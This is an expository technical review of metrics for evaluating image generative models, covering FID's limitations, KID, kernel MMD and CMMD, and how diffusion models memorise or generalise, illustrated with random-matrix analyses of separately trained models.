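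In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) applied three standard normality tests to the features of 30,000 COCO photographs, and all three overwhelmingly rejected normality. They also point out that a network that separates 1,000 classes with a linear final layer should produce clustered features.

The *Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID* (2024) gives a two-dimensional example of what can go wrong. It compares a round Gaussian, the reference, with a mixture of four smaller Gaussians centred at (λ, 0), (0, λ), (−λ, 0) and (0, −λ). If the reference has variance 1 in each direction, the four Gaussians need variance 1 − λ²/2 to keep the overall covariance the same. At λ = 0 they coincide with the reference. As λ approaches √2 they shrink to four points, the coin-flip points rotated by 45 degrees, but the Fréchet formula gives zero throughout.

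By Gelbrich's bound, a high score still shows that the features have different distributions, but a low score doesn't show that the distributions are similar.

*What FID Hides* (2026) demonstrates this with images. A program started from 512 noise images of 64×64 pixels and adjusted the pixels until the mean and covariance of the images' Inception features matched those of ImageNet photographs. The resulting images were unrecognisable, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 scored by other real photographs. A similar experiment with CIFAR-10 gave 31.1 for the adjusted images and 76.0 for real ones.

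The comparison with real photographs probably exaggerates the effect. Much of the photographs' score of 58.6 is likely sampling error, because 512 images are very few for 2,048 features. The optimised images largely avoid that error, since the program fitted their sample mean and covariance directly. With far more images, the photographs' score should fall towards zero, and the optimised images could at best tie with them. Even a tie would be a serious failure for a measure of image quality, because the optimised images are unrecognisable.

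### Seat belts and bow ties

Inception's class scores are a linear function of its 2,048 features, so the features contain much the same information as the scores. The scores are for ImageNet classes, which do not include people or faces. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022), Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues mapped which parts of generated portraits affected FID most. These were usually outside the face, in places where the network had detected something like a seat belt, a bow tie or a mortarboard.

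They first selected generated images so that the number in each predicted class matched the number among the real images. FID fell by 8 to 11 per cent on five image collections. For a stronger test, they generated 250,000 candidates with StyleGAN2, adjusted a weight for each one to minimise FID, and drew 50,000 images with those weights as probabilities.

FID fell by 42 to 72 per cent, including a drop from 5.30 to 1.78 for faces, but the selected images didn't look clearly better. The Fréchet distance computed with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, fell by only 4 to 11 per cent.

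This is strong evidence that FID can improve a great deal while image quality stays the same, but weaker evidence against FID as a test of distributions. If 3 per cent of the training portraits show a seat belt, a generator that matches this share is closer to the training data than one that doesn't. But the small change in the CLIP distance suggests that most of the improvement was specific to Inception's features.

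The same thing can happen by accident. Projected FastGAN uses a network pretrained on ImageNet inside its discriminator. Its FID on faces was similar to StyleGAN2's, although its images had more distortions and StyleGAN2 scored clearly better on the CLIP distance. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID dependable for following a single training run or comparing small changes to one model. They recommend confirming larger claims with features from a network that wasn't trained on ImageNet.

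### Disagreement with human raters

In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) ran what was then the largest human evaluation of image generators. More than 1,000 people gave 207,000 judgements on images from 41 models, covering four image collections. Each person saw one image at a time and decided whether it was real or generated. The more often people were wrong about a model's images, the more realistic the researchers considered them.

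Diffusion models did best on three of the four collections and about as well as GANs on the fourth, of faces. FID often ranked GANs higher. Stein and colleagues measured variety separately and found that it didn't account for this disagreement between FID and the human judges. Lower variety in the diffusion models' images could have explained it, since people who see one realistic image at a time can't notice missing variety.

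Most of the mismatch between the rankings and the human judgements came from the Inception features rather than the Fréchet distance. With the same features, the Fréchet distance and a kernel distance ranked the models almost identically. Replacing Inception with DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, made the rankings agree with the human judgements.

Jayasumana and colleagues found an even sharper contradiction when they compared the full version of Muse, a text-to-image model, with a version that stopped refining its images early. Raters preferred the full version in 92.5 per cent of comparisons and the early-stopped one in 6.9 per cent, but the early-stopped version had the better FID, 18.42 against 21.40. In another test, randomly replacing a fifth of the codes that represent each image visibly damaged the pictures but improved FID from 21.40 to 18.02.

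The comparison of the two Muse versions isn't an entirely fair test of FID. The raters saw images made from one set of prompts, while FID compared images made from COCO captions with COCO photographs. Muse was also trained on a different dataset, so a better image may well resemble COCO less. Scores like FID measure similarity to a chosen reference set, which for text-to-image models is often not the training data.

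The spread of the reference images can also affect FID. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) finds that FID tends to follow sample quality when the reference images are similar to one another, but that it can get worse as samples improve when the reference images are widely dispersed. On such dispersed datasets, FID correlates more strongly with *recall*, a measure of how much of the real variety the samples cover.

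### Adding the third moment

Luzi, Jenne and colleagues (2023) extend FID to the third moment in *Using Skew to Assess the Quality of GAN-generated Image Features*. To compute their Skew Inception Distance (SID), they whiten the features of each set and average the product of every three features, which gives a table of *coskewness* for each set. They then take the cube root of each entry, so that its units match the other terms, and add the squared difference between the two tables to FID.

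A full table for 2,048 features would have 8.6 billion entries and take up 34 gigabytes, so they first reduce the features to their leading principal components. To check how much information this loses, they reduced the features, converted them back and used Inception to classify ImageNet's validation images from the result. Its accuracy was 77.2 per cent with all 2,048 components, 74.2 per cent with 512 and 68.4 per cent with 256.

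In their experiments, SID either behaved like FID or agreed better with human perception. But it is hard to interpret as a distance because they rescale the skewness term with two constants chosen for working well on their examples.

Luzi and colleagues also give two distributions that SID can't distinguish. One is a standard Gaussian. The other is a mixture that draws two-thirds of its samples from a Gaussian of variance ½ and one-third from a Gaussian of variance 2. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and no skewness, but their fourth moments are 3 and 4.5.

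The *kernel inception distance* (KID), which *Demystifying MMD GANs* introduced, also uses third moments but doesn't need to store them. It starts from a *kernel*, a function that measures the similarity of two images' feature vectors:

k(x, y) = (xᵀy/d + 1)³.

KID compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between the sets:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

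Here x and x′ are the feature vectors of independent real images, and y and y′ are those of independent generated images. The result is the squared *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models* (2023) explains that a kernel is an inner product between feature vectors longer than the original ones, and that MMD is the distance between the average longer vectors of the two sets.

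For KID, the longer list contains every product of up to three Inception features. Expanding the cube gives

MMD² = 3‖Δ₁‖²/d + 3‖Δ₂‖²/d² + ‖Δ₃‖²/d³,

where Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ are the differences between the two sets' first, second and third moments. The middle term is a squared Frobenius distance, so, as with pixel covariance, the largest components dominate it.

KID has a simple unbiased estimator, which averages only over pairs of different images. Li and Chen's covariance test uses the same idea, and both estimates are sometimes slightly negative. If the features have mean zero and the kernel is (xᵀy)², MMD² equals the squared Frobenius distance between the covariance matrices.

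*The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026) notes that a cubic kernel compares moments only up to the third. If we applied KID directly to the two coordinates of the coin-flip example, it would be zero for all three distributions. KID also failed to detect the images that *What FID Hides* optimised. Its estimate was 0.0000086 for real photographs and −0.000052 for the optimised images, both close to zero. *Cursive* (2026) reports that KID only weakly tracked the severity of several artificial faults.

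### Kernels that compare whole distributions

Raising the power of the kernel would add more moments, but some pair of distributions would always escape. The Gaussian kernel includes every order at once:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²)).

The *bandwidth* σ sets how close two feature vectors have to be to count as similar. With this kernel,

MMD² = average over t of |φ(t) − ψ(t)|²,

where φ and ψ are the characteristic functions of the real and generated features, and t comes from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1/σ in every direction. If MMD is zero, the two characteristic functions must agree everywhere, because that Gaussian gives some weight to every region. A characteristic function determines its distribution, so the distributions are the same. *M3-Score* (2026) uses the Gaussian kernel for this reason. Kernels with this property are called *characteristic*.

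In the coin-flip example, the squared MMD with a Gaussian kernel (σ = 1) is 0.055 between the two squares and 0.049 between either square and the Gaussian. The MMD therefore distinguishes all three distributions without a hand-picked feature such as x₁².

The guarantee holds for any bandwidth, but only with unlimited data. Raising σ to 10 makes the squared MMD between the coin flips and the Gaussian about three million times smaller. A few dozen samples of each distribution are enough to detect the difference with σ = 1, but with σ = 10 it takes about eight million samples for the difference to reach three standard errors.

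*Bi-fidelity Variational Auto-encoder for Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) gives an error bound for MMD estimates that shrinks as the inverse square root of the sample size. If the kernel is bounded, the error bound doesn't grow with the number of features. However, it limits only the estimation error, and the difference being estimated may still be too small to detect.

Jayasumana and colleagues combine a Gaussian kernel with CLIP features in a score they call CMMD. It ranked the two Muse versions as the raters did, and the score worsened when they damaged the images. In their example of four Gaussians moving apart, MMD rose from 0 to 245 on their scale while the Fréchet distance stayed at zero. CMMD was stable with small samples, whereas FID needed more than 20,000 images. Although CMMD compares every image with every other, it took 0.07 seconds with 30,000 images, compared with 7 seconds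 for the Fréchet distance.

CMMD's bandwidth is 10, which may make it less sensitive than the theory suggests. If we scale the CLIP features to length 1, as people usually do, the kernel is proportional to

exp(c/100) = 1 + c/100 + c²/20,000 + …,

where c is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. The second-order term has only 1/200 of the weight of the first. In practice, CMMD would then compare little more than the average feature vectors, which could also explain why it needs so few images. Its agreement with human raters would be mainly evidence for CLIP's features. *M3-Score*, which evaluates generated medical images, reduces this problem by averaging over several bandwidths based on the median distance between images.

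A characteristic kernel also makes a mismatch harder to interpret. With pixel covariance, we can display the pattern whose variance differs most between the generated and training images. MMD gives one number that combines infinitely many features. We can find the images that the generator produces too often or too rarely by comparing their average similarity to each set, but we can't tell from this which property of those images is responsible.

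The guarantee covers only the distribution of the features. If the network discards information about the images, no kernel applied to its features can recover it.

### FID in 2025 and 2026

FID remains the standard score despite these objections. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) calls it the most popular automatic metric. Many papers report it alongside a newer metric, such as CMMD in *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025).

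On ImageNet, FID no longer reliably separates the best models. Vashist and colleagues compare a GAN, StyleGAN-XL, with a diffusion model, DiT-XL/2, that has a similar FID (2.09 and 1.92, respectively). The average distance from a generated image's features to the nearest real ones was 76 for the GAN and 58 for the diffusion model. In another pair, the model with the better FID (1.24 against 1.48) had a much worse Fréchet distance with DINOv2 features (213 against 139).

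Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained generators directly on the Fréchet distance in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*. Earlier attempts had estimated the covariance from one training batch, which is too few images. Yang and colleagues kept running averages of the feature moments over many batches and adjusted the generator using only the current batch of 1,024 images. This lowered FID from 3.31 to 0.81, whereas using one batch alone raised it to 3.84.

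They also introduce a broader score, FDr⁶, which uses six feature networks. For each network, they divide the generator's squared Fréchet distance from the training images by that of real validation images, then average the six ratios. These are their results for one small generator after training with different features:

| Features used for the extra training | FID | FDr⁶ | CLIP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
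| None | 3.31 | 13.70 | 23.30 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 | 21.07 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 5.85 | 10.84 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 | 9.81 |
| (Real validation images) | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

SigLIP and MAE are newer feature networks. Training on SigLIP features more than doubled FID, but it improved FDr⁶ far more than training on Inception features did and produced images with better object structure. The CLIP column is the fairest test because none of these generators trained on CLIP features. The FDr⁶ in the fourth row is partly a training score because three of the six networks used to compute FDr⁶ also supplied the training features.

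With the same three networks, the largest version of this generator reached an FDr⁶ of 1.89. In a separate study, raters preferred images from the retrained generators to those from the originals, but they chose real photographs over the best generator's images more than half the time. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that FDr⁶ compares only means and covariances, so it has the same mathematical limitation as FID.

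*AdvFD* (2026) calls the gap between training and held-out features "Fréchet hacking". To counter it, the paper adds a feature network that keeps changing along with the generator, which makes it harder to improve the score without improving the images. *FeaTok* (2026) instead reports FDr⁶ in its main results and FID in an appendix, where it notes that its best FIDs are all below 1.68, the score of real validation images.

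A generator can have a lower FID than real validation photographs without producing more realistic images, because FID measures only how closely the mean and covariance of a set's features match those of the training images. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the validation set and each generated set contained 50,000 images, so sample size alone doesn't explain the generators' lower scores. The validation photographs may differ slightly, as a collection, from the training photographs. The generated features may also vary less, which would reduce the bias in their score.

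## Training covariance, memorisation and generalisation

A generator that returns random training images has the training covariance, up to a factor of (n − 1)/n, whereas one that has learned the true distribution has the population covariance, which differs from the training covariance by sampling noise. Copying therefore scores better than a perfect generator if we compare generators only with their training images. We can see this by also comparing them with held-out images.

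### Copying as a way to pass the test

Suppose we train on half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and hold back the other half. For Gaussian data with the effective dimension of CIFAR-10, sampling noise puts the covariance matrix of 25,000 images about 2.0 per cent from the population covariance. If we generate so many images that their own sampling error is negligible, four generators would have these relative Frobenius distances:

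| Generator | From the training half | From the held-out half |
|---|---|---|
| Copies its training images | 0 | 2.9% |
| Gaussian clone of its training images | 0 | 2.9% |
| Perfect | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Covariance wrong by 10% | 10.2% | 10.2% |

The covariance of a perfect generator's samples is about equally far from the covariances of the training half and the held-out half. A smaller distance from the training half suggests that the generator has reproduced chance features of the training set, and two large distances show that its covariance is wrong. If the generator is closer to the held-out half, the cause is probably chance or a difference in image collection or processing. The two sets in any comparison of sample covariances should be the same size.

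The first two rows are identical, so a gap between the distances doesn't prove that the generator copies images. The gap can also be too small to notice. If one sample in ten is a copy and the rest come from a perfect generator, the distances are 1.8 and 2.0 per cent. To detect copying, we have to look at individual images. *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2020) tests whether generated samples lie closer to the training set than held-out images do. *Feature Likelihood Divergence* (2023) estimates a probability density from the generated samples and classifies a generator as overfitted if that density is higher for training images than for unseen ones.

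FID has the same weakness as pixel covariance. *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz, 2020) compared a GAN with a program that returned training images. The GAN's FID was 38.6 against both the training and the test images. The copying program scored 0.51 against the training images and 5.63 against the test images. It therefore had a better (lower) FID than the GAN even on held-out data, and only the difference between its two scores indicated that it was copying.

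Gulrajani and colleagues attribute this to how few samples such scores need. If m images are enough to estimate a score accurately, the score can't distinguish a good generator from a stored collection of about m² of its samples, because m random draws from the collection will seldom include the same image twice. For a training set of 50,000 images, m is only about 224. Photographs have a steep spectrum, which makes their covariance easy to estimate and also easy to match by copying.

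An alternative is to train a new neural network to tell generated images from real ones, using about ten million samples. With that many samples, a program that copies training images repeats itself enough to affect the score. On held-out images, the score was 12.9 for the GAN and 14.7 for the copying program (lower is better).

### Why a diffusion model might copy

A diffusion network flexible enough to minimise the usual training objective exactly would memorise its training data. Its estimate of the clean image would be a weighted average of the training images, in which an image at distance D from the noisy input has a weight proportional to exp(−D²/(2σ²)). At low noise (small σ), nearly all the weight falls on the nearest training image. Vastola (2025), in *Generalization through variance*, notes that sampling with this ideal denoiser reproduces only training examples.

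A linear denoiser trained on the same images produces their Gaussian clone instead. The first two rows of the table therefore come from the same training objective, one with a completely flexible network and the other with a linear one.

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, contrast diffusion models with supervised learning, where a classifier can fit all its training labels and still do well on new data. A diffusion model that has fully memorised its training set can't generalise, because it only produces copies of the training examples.

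However, a model can fit the training objective perfectly without copying its training images. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi et al., 2026) analyses very wide networks whose weights barely move during training, with a number of training images proportional to the dimension. Early in training, the denoiser is nearly linear and its samples are approximately Gaussian. Later, the training error falls to zero because the denoiser develops narrow bumps around the training images. At a typical new input, which lies outside these bumps, the denoiser behaves as if the data were pure noise. This kind of overfitting destroys the samples' covariance, so a covariance test should detect it. The model starts copying training images only at a still later stage.

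Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Diffusion Models via Probability Flow Distance*, also argue for measuring two distances, one from the training set and one from the true distribution. Distance from the training set is misleading on its own, because a model that outputs static is far from every training image. The true distribution of photographs is unknown, so they used a large pretrained diffusion model in its place and trained smaller models on its samples. With few training samples, the smaller models' distance from the large model's distribution first fell and then rose as training continued, so stopping early would have given a better generator.

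### Linear diffusion models with limited data

Merger and Goldt calculate how far a linear diffusion model's distribution is from the true one when the model is trained on N images drawn from a d-dimensional Gaussian. The model's samples have the training covariance plus a small variance c in every direction. This extra variance can come from a penalty on large weights or from the finite number of sampling steps.

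With fewer images than dimensions, the training images have zero variance in at least d − N directions, and these missing directions dominate the KL divergence from the true distribution. If c is 0.0001, a missing direction whose true variance is 1 adds 4.1 to the divergence, while one with a true variance of 0.001 adds only 0.7. A shortage of images therefore does less harm when the data have a steep spectrum. Raising c reduces the divergence due to missing directions but eventually hides real structure, and the best value of c falls as the number of images grows or the spectrum becomes steeper.

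With more images than dimensions, the KL divergence per dimension is about d/(4N), whatever the spectrum. Whitening both distributions with the population covariance leaves the KL divergence unchanged but turns the true covariance into the identity matrix I, so the result doesn't depend on the spectrum. If S is the whitened training covariance, then for small errors the divergence is a quarter of ‖S − I‖², which averages about d²/N. The total is therefore about d²/(4N). For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this gives 0.015 per dimension, or 47 in total.

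The rule assumes that c is much smaller than any true variance and that N is well above d. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (Pai, Stančević and colleagues, 2026) studies a closely related quantity, how much a generated sample reveals about its training set. For a linear model with N = 2d, the paper's formula gives 0.153 per dimension, compared with 0.125 from d/(4N), and the two values converge as N grows.

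Merger and Goldt found that the average denoising error on unseen images stops improving noticeably at about N = d, although the KL divergence continues to fall. The error can therefore level off while more data would still improve the model's covariance. They saw a similar levelling-off in U-Nets trained on photographs, and copying also faded at roughly N = d.

The steepness of the spectrum hardly changes where this happens, partly because the networks learn to predict the noise, which gives small components a lot of weight. If a linear network predicts the clean image instead, the largest components dominate its error, and with a steep spectrum the test error is almost the same for very different amounts of data. The largest components also dominate the Frobenius distance, so it is similarly insensitive to the amount of data when the spectrum is steep.

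### Two networks and the same starting noise

We can also test for dependence on the training set by training two models on separate images and checking whether they agree. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of U-Nets on non-overlapping sets of CelebA faces, with set sizes from one image to 100,000. They then gave both networks the same starting noise and compared the resulting faces.

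With up to 100 training images, each of the two networks produced near copies of images from its own training set. With 1,000, the faces still resembled training images but were distorted. With 100,000, the two networks produced almost the same face, which didn't resemble any image in either training set.

This agreement is strong evidence that the larger models were not copying their training data, since copies from separate sets would have differed. It is weaker evidence that they had learned the right distribution. Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as near-zero variation between models and point out that this leaves out any error the models share. For example, two Gaussian models fitted to large, separate sets of faces would also agree closely, but both would generate blurry images.

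### Three overlaps

Maillard and Goldt ask what this agreement implies about the learned distribution. They study the linear generator that produces Gaussian clones from white noise z, sometimes with a small constant added to every eigenvalue of the training covariance. The formulas below leave out that constant. They define three *overlaps*, each the absolute value of the cosine of an angle, so 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction:

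- **m, memorisation:** the overlap between a generated sample and the training image most like it, averaged over samples
- **q, convergence:** the overlap between the samples that two separately trained generators make from the same z, averaged over z
- **Q, recovery:** the overlap between the leading principal components of the two generators' covariance matrices

The artificial data are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction except one, u, where the variance is 1 + β. The direction u represents a hidden factor that affects many pixels together, such as lighting.

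With a single training image, every sample is a multiple of that image, so m = 1. When the dimension is very large, m falls roughly as √(2 ln n / n) as the number of images n grows, reaching 0.30 with 100 images and 0.12 with 1,000. The dimension doesn't appear in this formula, whereas copying by U-Nets faded at roughly N = d. A linear generator only blends its training images, so its samples stop resembling any one of them with far fewer training images than samples from a network that can store the images separately.

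### Noise in the eigenvalues and the recovery threshold

The other two overlaps depend on γ = n/d, the number of training images per dimension. Even if the true variance is 1 in every direction, the eigenvalues of a training covariance are not all 1. By the *Marchenko–Pastur law*, they spread over the range from

(1 − 1/√γ)² to (1 + 1/√γ)²

when n and d are both large. With four images per dimension, the range is 0.25 to 2.25. With 100, it is 0.81 to 1.21. If γ is below 1, a fraction 1 − γ of the eigenvalues are also exactly zero.

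The convergence overlap q is the square of the average of √λ, where λ is an eigenvalue drawn from this distribution. It rises smoothly towards 1 as the eigenvalues approach 1. The extra variance along u has no effect on q in the limit, because u is only one of d directions.

Recovery of u is abrupt. If γ is below β⁻², the leading components of the two generators are unrelated and Q is zero. Above this threshold,

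Q = (β²γ − 1) / (β(1 + βγ)).

For d = 1,000, the formulas give these values for a weak factor (β = 0.5) and a strong one (β = 4):

| Training images | q | Q, weak factor | Q, strong factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 250 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3,000 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 8,000 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| 40,000 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

With 3,000 images and a weak factor, the two generators make nearly the same sample from the same noise, but their leading components are unrelated. The true variance along u is 1.5, while sampling noise alone produces eigenvalues up to 2.49, so u can't be distinguished from the noise. The threshold for recovering u is 4,000 images for this factor and about 63 for the strong one. With the strong factor, recovery begins well before the generators' samples agree.

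The first generator retains the weak factor. Its variance along u equals the training variance, which with 3,000 images is typically within 2.6 per cent of the true value. Anyone who already knew u could confirm this, but principal component analysis of the samples would not find u. Failure to recover u therefore matters most to someone, such as a scientist, who wants to use the generator to discover the structure of the data.

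Maillard and Goldt relate each overlap to a distance from the true distribution. The KL divergence per dimension is at least −½ ln q and goes to zero as q approaches 1. They relate Q to the *maximum-sliced distance*, which measures how much two distributions differ along the single direction where they differ most. For Gaussians with the same mean, their version is half the largest error in the variance along any direction. When β is large enough, this distance shrinks in proportion to √(1 − Q) as Q approaches 1. For β below 1, including the weak factor in the table, noise in the other directions determines the distance at every sample size, so Q provides little information about it.

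The link between q and the KL divergence relies on the distributions being Gaussian or similar. If the data form several clusters and both generators miss the same ones, their samples can agree even though both are far from the true distribution.

### Recovery on photographs

On CelebA, Q is already large with few images and rises gradually, without a threshold, because the spectrum is steep. In the idealised CIFAR-10 spectrum, the first component has about 2.5 times the variance of the second, and Gaussian data with this spectrum would give a Q of about 0.96 with only 100 images. In both generators' samples, a broad pattern of light has the most variance, as it does in almost any set of photographs.

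Maillard and Goldt therefore define a version of Q that removes the spectrum. They take the Fourier transform of each image and divide every wave's coefficient by its standard deviation across the images, so that all waves count equally. They compute the correlation matrix of these coefficients for each of two separate sets of images. Q* is the overlap between the leading eigenvectors of the two matrices, and it depends on correlations between different waves.

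Q* rises sharply as the number of CelebA images increases. A test of what it measures used phase-randomised faces, which keep the spectrum but have no correlations between waves. For these, Q* stayed close to zero at every sample size, while q and Q were unaffected. This is good evidence that q and Q can be high for images that contain no faces.

The match with the theory is only qualitative. The theoretical threshold depends on n/d, but the researchers plot the photograph results against n divided by image width. For a 64 × 64 greyscale image, they therefore divide n by 64 instead of by d = 4,096.

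Q* also rises sharply for random ImageNet patches, but this result is harder to interpret. The waves in such patches should be nearly uncorrelated, so some of the correlation may come from the jump in brightness between opposite borders rather than from the scenes.

The researchers trained U-Nets on separate sets of CelebA faces, as Kadkhodaie and colleagues had done, and computed the overlaps from generated images. As the training sets grew, the models copied their training images less and agreed with each other more. Q was again uninformative, but Q* rose sharply. Images from the original experiment gave the same result, although it used a different denoiser and sampling method.

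While a diffusion model is copying its training data, its samples have nearly the same covariance as that data, so Q* for two such models is close to the value for their two training sets. A rise in Q* at that stage would reflect the data rather than what the networks had learned. Q* also compares the models only with each other. A better test of fidelity would compute the same overlap between generated and held-out images.

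### Why separately trained models agree

Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trace much of the agreement between diffusion models to the mean and covariance of the training data. They trained U-Nets and diffusion transformers on separate sets of 30,000 small face photographs. All four networks generated similar faces from the same starting noise. The linear models for the different sets generated images that were nearly identical to each other and similar to the networks' images.

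The researchers then split the data so that the mean or variance differed along a chosen principal component. Networks trained on the two parts agreed much less. This supports their explanation, though such a split can also change higher-order statistics.

For linear models, they show how a shortage of data affects the denoiser. Averaged over possible training sets, it behaves as if the noise variance were κ instead of σ², where

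κ = σ² + (κ/n) Σⱼ λⱼ/(λⱼ + κ)

and λⱼ are the population variances. Suppose all the variances are 1, there are as many images as dimensions, and σ² is 0.01. Then κ is about 0.105, and the average denoiser keeps 90 per cent of the noisy value where the ideal one would keep 99 per cent. Components with less variance than κ suffer most.

Wang and colleagues conclude that limited data reduce the variance of generated fine detail. For linear models, this is true of the average of the images that many generators, each trained on a different dataset, would make from the same noise, but not of a typical generator's samples. Each generator's samples have the covariance of its own training data, and the variance of those data is correct on average in every direction.

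Their measurements on trained networks do show missing variance. U-Nets trained on up to 1,000 images mostly copied them. With 3,000 images, the generated faces were new but unusually smooth, and their medium- and small-variance components varied too little. This error was gone at about 30,000 images. The linear theory doesn't explain the missing variance, but it matters for the covariance test because a model that has just stopped copying may match the training covariance less well than one that still copies.

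Pai and colleagues saw a similar stage on ImageNet, with models of four sizes and training sets of 10 to 100,000 images. When the training set was just large enough for copying to stop, the samples were new but blurred, and they became more realistic with more data. Copying declined gradually over more than a tenfold increase in training images, and larger models could memorise larger sets.

The linear theory predicts less well which images two networks will disagree about. Across 1,000 starting noises, the rank correlation between predicted and observed disagreement was 0.33, and the networks disagreed far more than the theory predicts. In the theory, agreement on the largest components improves as soon as the training set grows, but agreement on fine detail requires much more data. Most of the improvement in the networks' agreement was also in the largest components.

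A generative model can match the bulk of the spectrum before it recovers the leading structure, or the other way round. Variances along the principal components of held-out images test the bulk, and the strongest correlations between waves test the leading structure.
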